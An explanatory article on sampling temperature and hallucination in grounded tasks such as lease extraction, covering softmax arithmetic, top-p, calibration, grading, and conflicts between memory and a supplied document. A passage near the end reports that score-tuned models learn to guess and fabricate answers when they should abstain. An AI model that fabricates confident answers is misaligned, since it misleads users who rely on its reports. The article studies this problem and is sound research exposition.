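# Hallucination and sampling temperature: does temperature zero keep a language model's text closer to its source?

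## What temperature and grounding mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes the probability of every possible next token, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one.

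Many uses of these models require the output to match a particular text, the source. For example, a tenant uploads a lease and asks when it ends, an insurer extracts dates and amounts from claim forms, or a news site summarizes its own articles. Models sometimes alter details of the source or add details it does not contain, which people call hallucination. A common remedy is to lower the temperature, often to zero. Noble (2024), in *What is LLM Temperature?*, an explainer for IBM, recommends low settings for technical documentation, though Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, observe that guides giving such advice rarely cite evidence. The question is whether, given the same model and source, temperature zero yields less unsupported content, meaning anything that the source contradicts or does not contain.

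### From logits to a token

At each step the model takes in the source, the question and whatever part of the answer already exists. From these it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which can run to more than 100,000 entries. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

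Suppose a lease says that a tenancy began in 2019, and a user asks a language model for the year. For simplicity, assume that each year is a single token and that only four years are likely enough to matter, with logits of 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (the year in the lease) | 4 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
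| 2018 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The chance of a wrong year is about one in three at T = 1 and about one in eight at T = 0.5. At T = 2, a wrong year is slightly more likely than the right one.

The order of the candidates is the same in every column, and no temperature above zero can change it. The ratio between two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), which stays above 1 whenever z_i is the larger logit. For 2019 against 2018, the ratio is 7.4 at T = 0.5, 2.7 at T = 1 and 1.6 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the probability of the highest-scoring token relative to the others. This helps against sampling error, where a wrong token is drawn although the right one scored highest. It does not help with model error, where a wrong token scored highest.

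Temperature zero is a convention, because the formula would divide by zero. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) explain in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that the probability of the top token approaches 1 as T falls towards zero, provided that no other token ties with it, and that all tokens become equally likely as T grows without bound. In the lease example, 2019 already has a probability of 0.99995 at T = 0.1. So when a user sets the temperature to zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Picking the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable answer as a whole, since a slightly less probable first word can lead to a much more probable sentence.

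Many systems offer a second control over randomness, called nucleus sampling or top-p, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. With p = 0.85 and T = 1, the lease example keeps 2019 and 2018, which together hold 0.90, and rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The software discards 2021 and 2009, so they can't be chosen. Temperature instead changes the ratios between all the tokens and leaves even the least likely some chance.

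Temperature and top-p also interact. If the software applies temperature first, then at T = 0.5 the year 2019 has a probability of 0.87, so a top-p of 0.85 removes every other candidate and the result is the same as greedy decoding. An experiment that varies temperature while keeping top-p well below 1 may therefore compare settings that differ less in practice than their temperatures suggest.

Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p for open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, where many continuations are acceptable. They distinguished this from directed generation, such as translation and summarization, where the input limits which outputs are acceptable. Tasks with a source are directed generation, so findings about dull or rambling stories apply to them only in part.

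### Repeatable output is a separate matter

People sometimes choose temperature zero because they want the same input to give the same output, which is a separate goal from grounding. Renze and Guven gave nine models multiple-choice exams and found no statistically significant change in overall accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, so they recommended zero, partly because it makes results easiest to reproduce.

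Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

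The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of limited precision, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. This shifts the logits slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When He replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though they took longer to generate.

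Fixing a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, while variation from arithmetic and serving needs a separate remedy. With the arithmetic held constant, a system at temperature one with a fixed seed can therefore repeat its output exactly.

Whether an answer repeats and whether the source supports it are thus two different properties. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the text varied without losing accuracy. And if a model gives 2018 the highest logit for the lease, greedy decoding will return 2018 repeatedly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the two properties separately on 256 maths problems, using greedy decoding throughout. Switching between two implementations of attention,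 the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, changed the text of 55% of the answers. Accuracy was 90.2% with one implementation and 92.6% with the other, but Verma considers the testing too limited to rank them.

### Grounded and factual

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that "hallucination" can mean either that an output conflicts with the facts of the world or that it departs from its source. An output is factual if it is true of the world, and grounded, or faithful, if its source supports it. The two usually go together, but an output can be factual without being grounded, or grounded without being factual.

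If a news article reports a company's profits but never names its chief executive, a summary that adds the correct name from the model's training data is factual but not grounded. The addition may look harmless, but a model that fills in names this way will give the former chief executive's name if the post has changed hands since its training data ended. Conversely, if a clerk mistakenly typed 2019 into a lease for a tenancy that began in 2020, the answer "2019" is grounded but false. It is still the right answer for data extraction, because the task is to report what the document contains.

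People who give advice about temperature often promise "factual accuracy". Much of the research behind that advice tests models on general knowledge without giving them a source, so its results are only indirect evidence about grounding.

FaithBench is a set of machine-written summaries in which human annotators marked every passage that departed from the source. Its labels distinguish departures by how much they matter. The examples below are invented and based on a lease under which a tenant rents a flat in Lyon from March 2019 for €900 a month.

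| Label | Meaning | Example in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (unwanted) | The source contradicts it | "The rent is €950 a month." |
| Extrinsic (unwanted) | The source neither supports nor implies it, and it is not factual | "The tenant paid a deposit of €1,800", where there was no deposit |
| Benign | Absent from the source, but backed by common knowledge or logic, so that a reader would accept it | "The flat is in Lyon, France." |
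| Questionable | Readers may disagree on whether it departs from the source at all | "The flat is modestly priced." |

The chief executive's name would probably count as benign, but it is still unsupported content under the strict definition, since the article does not contain it. The choice of definition changes the results considerably. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted content, they found hallucinations in 49% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which put it fourth of ten models. When they also counted questionable and benign content, the figure rose to 84% and the model tied for seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second place to first. The rates are high because the researchers picked cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so they reveal little about ordinary summaries. But they show that two studies can report different hallucination rates for the same text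 because only one of them counts harmless additions.

### How researchers score grounding

Human labels are the usual standard, but people do not always agree. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucination, labelled the 660 summaries in FaithBench. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.75 for telling clean summaries from those with unwanted content, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate option. Those scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

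Human labelling is also slow, so many studies use a second language model as a judge. Its accuracy depends on the task. When Moslonka and colleagues had a judge compare short answers with a reference answer, it agreed with the human verdict in 1,275 of 1,333 cases (95.7%). Checking every claim in a summary against a long source is harder. On FaithBench's deliberately difficult cases, the best automatic detector of 2024 scored 58%, while guessing would score 50%. Newer judges are surely better, but the results of older experiments still include the errors of the judges used at the time.

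Researchers can avoid judges by building the source around answers they already know. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, fills a database with invented people, leases and job evaluations, then uses templates to turn the records into documents, so the database serves as the answer key. Some questions concern a person who appears nowhere in the documents, or the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The correct response to these questions is abstention, which means saying that the source does not contain the answer, and any specific answer is a fabrication.

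Roig uses "grounding" to mean accuracy on questions that a single document answers, which is narrower than the usual meaning, and reports fabrication separately. The method suits short answers but cannot grade a free-form summary. Roig also acknowledges that success on template-written documents does not guarantee success on real ones.

Even with an answer key, a grader has to find the answer in what the model wrote. Verma used three different rules to extract the final number from the same set of answers to 1,319 maths problems, and the scores were 90%, 88% and 55%. The rule that produced the 55% score sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. If a higher temperature makes a model stray more often from the requested format, its score under a rule like this will fall even if its answers are still correct.

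Errors of this sort matter because the effect of temperature can be small. Roig's larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), found that a model's overall accuracy typically differed by only about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, on documents totalling around 32,000 tokens. If 10% of answers contain unsupported content at temperature zero and 12% at temperature one, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers will report rates of 12.5% and 14%, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 1.5. The problem is worse if the judge's mistakes depend on temperature. If the true rate is 10% at both settings, but the more varied wording at temperature one raises false alarms from 5% to 7% of sound answers, the judge will report a difference of 1.8 points where none exists.

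Chance adds to the uncertainty. If two settings have the same true rate of 10% and each is tested on 1,000 separate questions, their measured rates will often differ by 2 points or more. Roig's data include an example of this noise, in which one model, run at temperature zero on two servers of the same type, fabricated answers to 24.0% of the unanswerable questions on one server and 21.6% on the other.

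## How less randomness could reduce unsupported text

Whether a lower temperature brings an answer closer to its source depends on how the unsupported content arises.

### Sampling errors and model errors

Greedy decoding removes sampling errors but keeps model errors, in which a wrong token has the highest logit. If a model gives 2018 a higher logit than 2019 in the lease example, random sampling would still occasionally produce the correct year, 2019, but greedy decoding never would.

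Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, studied sampling errors in arithmetic. They took 100 maths solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had got right with greedy decoding, and examined the points where the most probable next token was a whole number. At each point they compared the accuracy of continuing greedily with the expected accuracy of sampling that one token and then continuing greedily. They call the difference the sampling risk. In one problem about sports gear, the solution reaches the words "So the cleats cost". The most probable continuation, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while the less probable 30 starts a different calculation (30 − 20 = 10) and leads to 105. The risk tended to be higher where the model was less certain of the next token. Because the researchers started only from correct solutions, they could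 not find cases where sampling rescues a wrong one.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) offers evidence of model errors by examining confident hallucinations in Mistral and Qwen models, with ten samples for each. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the samples repeated the same wrong entity, such as a name. At 0.7, the figure was still 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and the correct entity appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0, the wrong entity appeared less often, but the text became incoherent without becoming more accurate. The results show that changing the temperature does little to correct model errors, but they don't show how common these errors are, because the study selected ones that the models made confidently.

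### How temperature changes the odds

Consider a choice between two tokens, one supported by the source and one unsupported. If the supported token has probability p at T = 1, its odds are p / (1 − p). The softmax makes the ratio of the two probabilities exp((z_1 − z_2) / T), which is the same as exp(z_1 − z_2) raised to the power 1/T. So:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

When a model chooses between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. A supported token with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5, so its probability rises to 0.988. A supported token with probability 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 9, so its probability falls to 0.31, and at temperature zero it falls to 0.

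With more than two candidates, the rule holds for every pair. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that changing the temperature is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. They also prove that this is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always leaves the top choice unchanged.

The two-token case understates how much high temperatures can increase unsupported text. If the supported token has probability 0.99 at T = 1 and 1,000 unsupported tokens share the remaining 1% equally, the chance of drawing an unsupported token at T = 2 is 76%, compared with 9% if a single unsupported token held the whole 1%. At T = 0.5, dividing the 1% among 1,000 tokens instead lowers the chance, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens that would be wrong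 at any given point, so raising the temperature above 1 is riskier than in the two-token case, unless top-p or a similar method discards the improbable tokens first.

### How small risks add up

A model chooses many tokens when it writes an answer, and a small risk of an unsupported token at each choice can add up to a large risk for the whole text. The table gives the probability that a text is fully supported if each choice is between one supported and one unsupported token, the supported token has probability 0.99 at T = 1, and the choices are independent.

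| Number of choices | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

At temperature zero every entry would be 1, because the supported token is always the more probable one.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a model copies N tokens by random sampling. Copying is reliable as long as N times the error rate per token stays far below 1, and changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the model's confidence. By the odds rule, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 cuts an error rate of 1% per token to about 0.01%, so the model could copy a passage 100 times as long at the same risk.

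In practice the choices are not independent, because one wrong token changes what follows. If a model wrongly writes that the tenancy began in 2018, it may compute the tenancy's length from that date and get that wrong too. Errors then come in clusters. Suppose that on average one token in 100 is wrong, but that errors always come in runs of five. A new run then starts at only one token in 500, and about 82% of 100-token texts contain no error, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. The remaining texts each contain several errors.

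The risk also differs a lot from token to token. In "The tenancy began in 2019", only the year is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the supported token a probability of 0.9 at five points in a text and is certain of every other token. The chance that the text is fully supported is then 0.59 at T = 1 and 0.94 at T = 0.5, however long it is. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) raises both objections to the well-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs because a 0.99 chance of getting each token right leaves only a 0.37 chance of getting 100 tokens right. The paper relies on other people's results and reports no new measurements. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a compatible mathematical result. The accumulated error has an upper bound if tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, as in code,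 and a lower bound if distant parts of a text depend on each other, as in free-form writing.

Researchers disagree about whether models become less certain as they write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that uncertainty per token increases with length, and attributes this to models building on their own small mistakes. By contrast, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, usually fell as Llama models wrote more text. Part of the disagreement may be due to their sampling with a top-p of 0.9, which discards many of the improbable tokens that might otherwise introduce mistakes. If models grow more certain, the risk in long texts rises more slowly than the table suggests.

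Lowering the temperature can make text less predictable, the reverse of its usual effect, when one token depends on another. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a toy model that writes two tokens. The first is almost a coin toss, at 51% to 49%. The second is also nearly a coin toss if the first was the more probable token, but 99% certain if it was the less probable one. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the more probable first token more frequent, so more texts have an uncertain second token, and the total uncertainty (entropy) rises by about 2%. The effect is small, and they have not tested whether it matters in real models.

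### The argument from calibration

The examples so far have assumed that the right token is known. Users usually do not know it, and the case for greedy decoding then depends on whether the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives a 60% probability are correct.

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding always picks A and is right 60% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

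In general, sampling is right with probability Σ p_i² and greedy decoding with probability max p_i. Sampling can never do better, because no p_i is larger than the maximum:

Σ p_i² ≤ max p_i × Σ p_i = max p_i

With two candidates, the advantage of greedy decoding is at most 12.5 percentage points, when their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. There is no advantage when the model is certain or the candidates tie. With one strong candidate and many weak ones, the advantage can approach 25 points.

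Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove more generally that if a model's next-token probabilities are the true ones and the aim is to match the correct output, any method that sometimes produces a suboptimal output is not optimal. If the aim is to imitate the variety of human writing, randomness is necessary. Their theorem does not show that greedy decoding is optimal for a whole text, because taking the best token at each step can miss the best sequence.

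The argument also assumes that an answer is simply right or wrong. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that picking the most probable output is the best rule only under this kind of scoring, where a text that differs from the correct one by a single word counts as a complete failure. This scoring suits extracting a date from a lease much better than writing a summary, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

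A further assumption is that the user asks once. If a program can check answers automatically, for instance by running tests on code, it helps to generate several different attempts and keep one that passes. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. When variety isn't required, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single best output. A tenant who asks about a lease once, and has no automatic way to check the answer, has little use for variety.

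Many deployed models are not well calibrated, however. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, are remarkably well calibrated when answering questions. Instruction training with reinforcement learning breaks this calibration, as does step-by-step reasoning before answering. But greedy decoding does not need exact calibration to be more accurate than sampling. Sampling's expected accuracy is a weighted average of the candidates' chances of being right, so greedy decoding is more accurate whenever the top candidate has the best chance. This holds even if the model assigns that candidate a probability of 90% when it should assign 70%.

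### A test on questions about images

In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the calibration argument into a checkable condition and test it on models that answer questions about images. The source here is the image, although some questions also require outside knowledge.

Their theorem compares greedy decoding with methods that sample from a limited set of candidates. It uses the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in an answer and the true probability that the answer is right. Greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling if:

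confidence in the top answer − confidence in a sampled answer ≥ calibration error of top answers + calibration error of sampled answers

The accuracy of greedy decoding is at least its average confidence minus its average calibration error, and the accuracy of sampling is at most its average confidence plus its average calibration error. Greedy decoding is therefore at least as accurate as sampling if its average confidence exceeds sampling's by at least the sum of the two calibration errors. In the 60/40 example, the difference in confidence is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08, so the two errors may add up to at most 0.08. A second condition covers models whose top answers are confident and well calibrated but whose other answers are poorly calibrated. Greedy decoding may still be best if neither condition holds.

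Checking the condition requires questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues used 200 training questions from ChartQA, a chart-reading benchmark, to predict that greedy decoding would beat sampling from the top two to five candidates. Greedy decoding then had the best accuracy on the separate validation set, and the table shows its margin there over plain temperature sampling.

| Accuracy on ChartQA | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
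|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 83.1% | 79.6% | 76.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 82.1% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 23.5% | 21.9% | 19.7% | 8.8% |

The labels 3B and 7B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. In 24 of 27 comparisons across three benchmarks, three models and three temperatures, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the variation between runs. Sampling won only once, when LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.7% with top-p and 34.8% with greedy decoding on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions. LLaVA-1.5 also had the worst-calibrated top answers.

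The researchers examined 177 ChartQA questions that greedy decoding got right and sampling got wrong. Only 2.5% of the wrong answers were close equivalents of the right one. Many were far off, such as 26,000 where the chart showed 2.6. As in the arithmetic study, this selection leaves out questions that sampling got right and greedy decoding got wrong. The accuracy figures include both kinds of question.

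The beam search results on ChartQA do not fit the theory neatly. The theorem defines the greedy answer as the most probable whole answer, which greedy decoding can miss if the answer is longer than one token. Beam search keeps several partial answers and looks for the most probable whole answer, so it should come closer to the theorem's ideal. But with the smaller Qwen model, its accuracy was between 81.0% and 81.4%, compared with 83.1% for greedy decoding.

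Chen and colleagues also measured hallucination directly, using MM-HallBench, a test in which another model, GPT-4o, judges whether a response contains anything the image does not show or imply. The smaller Qwen model hallucinated in 34% of responses with greedy decoding and 36% with temperature sampling. With other sampling methods, the rate ranged from 35% to 43%. The test has only 96 examples, so the gap between greedy decoding and temperature sampling is about two responses and could easily be due to chance. The accuracy results are much stronger evidence for greedy decoding than the hallucination rates.

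### Where the gains should be largest

If the theory is right, lowering the temperature should help most when it starts out high. On MMMU, the smaller Qwen model scored between 43.6% and 45.4% in four runs when sampling from the top candidates at T = 0.3, and 45.4% with greedy decoding, so going from 0.3 to zero gained little. Troshin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in maths. Their sampler, which switches to greedy decoding at risky tokens, made little difference at temperatures of 0.5 and below but helped at higher ones.

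Weaker models should gain more from less randomness, since they are less often certain of the right token. Yang and colleagues tested Llama models on multiple-choice science and maths questions, which had no source text. The figures below are for sampling without a top-p limit.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6 | Accuracy at T = 1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.6% | 75.9% | 1.7 |
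| Llama-3-70B (base) | 74.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.7% | 59.7% | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.5% | 50.5% | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 53.5% | 37.0% | 16.5 |

The small models lost more than the large ones, and the base models lost more than the versions trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues attribute the second difference to the branching factor, the number of plausible next tokens, which instruction training typically cuts to between a half and a fifth of its original value. At the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2, so changing the temperature has little effect there.

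Long outputs should gain more from less randomness than short ones because they contain more chances to go wrong. But the DeepSeek model in the table, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, lost only about half as many points as the instruction-trained Llama model of the same size. Chen and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Greedy decoding throughout beat temperature sampling by 0.9 points on MMMU and 0.5 on ChartQA, but scored 0.4 lower on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Sampling the reasoning and choosing only the final answer greedily did better than sampling everything on all three. The benefit therefore depends on how many uncertain choices a text contains, and a long text may contain few. A single date extracted from a clearly written lease may contain none, in which case temperature zero and temperature one will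 return the same date.

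## Why the most probable text can still be unsupported

The case for greedy decoding assumes that the most probable token is usually supported by the source. For several reasons it may not be, even when the source is in the model's context. Each reason would produce a different pattern in a temperature sweep, an experiment that asks a model the same questions at several temperatures.

### Memory can outweigh the source

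When a model answers a question about a document, it draws on both the document and what it learned in training. Suppose a press release names a company's new chief executive, but her predecessor appears thousands of times in the training data. With the press release in its prompt, the model gives the predecessor a logit of 2.5 and the new chief executive 2.0. Greedy decoding then always names the predecessor. Sampling between the two names gives the right one 27% of the time at T = 0.5, 38% at T = 1 and 44% at T = 2.

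If such cases dominated a test, testing a range of temperatures would show the most unsupported answers at temperature zero and fewer as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature still would not fix the problem well, because with two candidates the right name's probability never reaches 50%, and at high temperatures other wrong names become more likely.

How often a model answers from memory instead of from the text it is given depends heavily on the setup. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions at temperature zero. Most of the questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film, and each one followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. Llama 4 Maverick did so 95% of the time for obscure subjects but only 72% for well-known ones.

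Models relied more on memory when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then switched to the sentence's answer 85% of the time, GPT-5.5 84% and DeepSeek V3 53%, though about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer. In a separate test on 100 questions, with no earlier answer in the conversation, all five models gave the document's answer 100% of the time when told to use only the document.

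Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, found much lower figures, also with greedy decoding. They collected quiz questions that each model answered correctly without documents, then supplied passages with the answer changed. They told the models to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if these looked mistaken. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the passage's answer only 20% to 25% of the time on average, depending on where in the passage it appeared. Four small open models did so 34% to 43% of the time. The other answers did not all come from memory, since a model could also hedge or name something else.

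Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer from memory, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer just 52% of Jeripity Venkata's questions that way. Zhou and colleagues also changed a single statement in a longer passage, so the rest of the text could still point to the original answer. Jeripity Venkata uses this second difference to reconcile two older results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in an existing passage, models ignored the document about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent new passages, models followed them about 96% of the time. An ordinary press release is consistent throughout, so it resembles the passages Xie and colleagues used.

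Zhou and colleagues also ran six of their systems at T = 0.7. All six gave the passage's answer more often than in the main greedy runs, by about 1 to 3.5 points. The change is in the direction we would expect from the chief executive example, but the researchers caution that the comparison was not matched because other settings differed too.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) replaced the answers in passages with false ones and measured how much probability models still gave the original answer. That probability averaged more than 5% per token in 47% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 42.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 33% to 35% for two smaller Qwen models. The paper counts all of these as cases where memory overrode the document. But greedy decoding would usually choose the document's answer over an original answer with a probability of 10%, which would appear only if sampling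 drew it. Some of these cases therefore support using temperature zero.

It is hard to predict whether a model will follow the document or its memory on a given question. Attention heads carry information from earlier text to the current position, and some seem to favour the document and others memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the document and memory changes slightly.

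A wrong answer can also come from the retrieved documents rather than the model's memory. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test from invented company facts that no model could remember. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are outdated, wrong or irrelevant. If a model gives last year's figure a higher logit than the current one, greedy decoding returns last year's figure every time.

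### Abstention can be the less probable response

Suppose a lease does not mention pets, and a user asks for the pet deposit. If the model assigns a 55% probability to an invented amount and 45% to "not in the document", it will fabricate an answer 55% of the time when sampling at T = 1 and every time with greedy decoding. If the probabilities are reversed, it will fabricate an answer 45% of the time when sampling and never with greedy decoding.

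A test set usually contains questions of both kinds, and their effects can cancel out. The table gives the overall fabrication rate on a set of unanswerable questions, where the model gives an invented answer a probability of 55% on some questions and 45% on the rest.

| Share of questions where the invented answer has 55% | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
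| 60% | 51% | 52% | 60% |

In the middle row, the overall fabrication rate is the same at both temperatures, but the fabrications are distributed differently. At T = 1 the model fabricates an answer to every question about half the time, while at temperature zero it always fabricates answers to half of the questions and never to the other half. A tester who didn't compare the results question by question might conclude that temperature has no effect. In the outer rows, the overall rate rises or falls with temperature, depending on which kind of question is more common. A developer who finds that temperature zero reduces fabrication on one set of documents therefore can't assume that it will on another.

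Greedy decoding's output also depends on how probability is divided among different wordings. If nothing favors one amount for a pet deposit, a model may put 15% on each of €200, €250, €300 and €500, and 40% on abstention. Sampling then fabricates an amount 60% of the time, but greedy decoding abstains, because no single amount is as probable as abstention. Greedy decoding can also fabricate when abstention is more probable overall. If abstention has 60%, split equally among answers that begin with "The", "There" and "Not", each opening has only 20%, so greedy decoding picks a single invented amount that has 40%.

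The most probable token at the point of decision, which a lower temperature favours, therefore may not belong to the more probable kind of response. There is little published evidence on how often abstention is only slightly less probable than the leading option on real documents.

### Training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why abstention is often improbable. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing is the better strategy however small the chance, so developers who tune their models to score well on such tests encourage them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.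 The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

They point out that the argument also covers models that search for documents before answering, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails. A question about a pet deposit that the lease never mentions is slightly different, since no guess can be right. But if nearly every question in the tests has an answer, tuning a model to do well on them does little to teach it when to abstain.

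Temperature acts only after training has set the logits. Suppose that a model would have put 60% on abstention for the pet deposit question, and that tuning for test scores cuts this to 5%, with the other 95% on one invented amount. Greedy decoding goes from always abstaining to never abstaining. Sampling now abstains 5% of the time at T = 1, 0.3% at T = 0.5 and 19% at T = 2. If this mechanism were the main cause of fabrication, the fabrication rate would be high and almost constant over the usual temperature range of 0 to 1. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring as a remedy. For example, if the instructions state that a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

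Their paper is better known for a mathematical result about base models, which people sometimes cite as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This error rate is the total probability the model puts on wrong answers, so it describes plain sampling at T = 1. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) develops further, uses a stricter definition, under which a model hallucinates if it gives false statements any positive probability. Neither measure shows which answer is most probable.

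Sampling can produce far more errors than greedy decoding. Suppose that 90% of the answers to birthday questions in the training data are dates and the other 10% are "I don't know", and that a user asks about someone whose birthday never appeared. At best, the model spreads the 90% evenly over 365 dates, at about 0.25% each. Sampling then gives a wrong date almost 90% of the time. Greedy decoding picks "I don't know", which is about 40 times as probable as any single date. A model can therefore have a high error rate as the theorem defines it and still make no errors on such questions at temperature zero.

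Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. At temperature zero, the model would probably have given the same response each time. If that response was a date, the user would not have seen the answer change, which is the most obvious sign of a guess.

Variation is not a reliable sign either. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1. The word was in the prompt, so the model failed to match text it had been given. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

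### The best next token can lead to a less probable answer

Models choose one token at a time, whereas the birthday example treated each answer as a single choice. If an answer with a date begins with "She was born on", the model chooses between answering and abstaining before it chooses the date. That opening has a 90% probability, so greedy decoding selects it and then has to add a date, even though each complete sentence with a date has a probability of only 0.25%.

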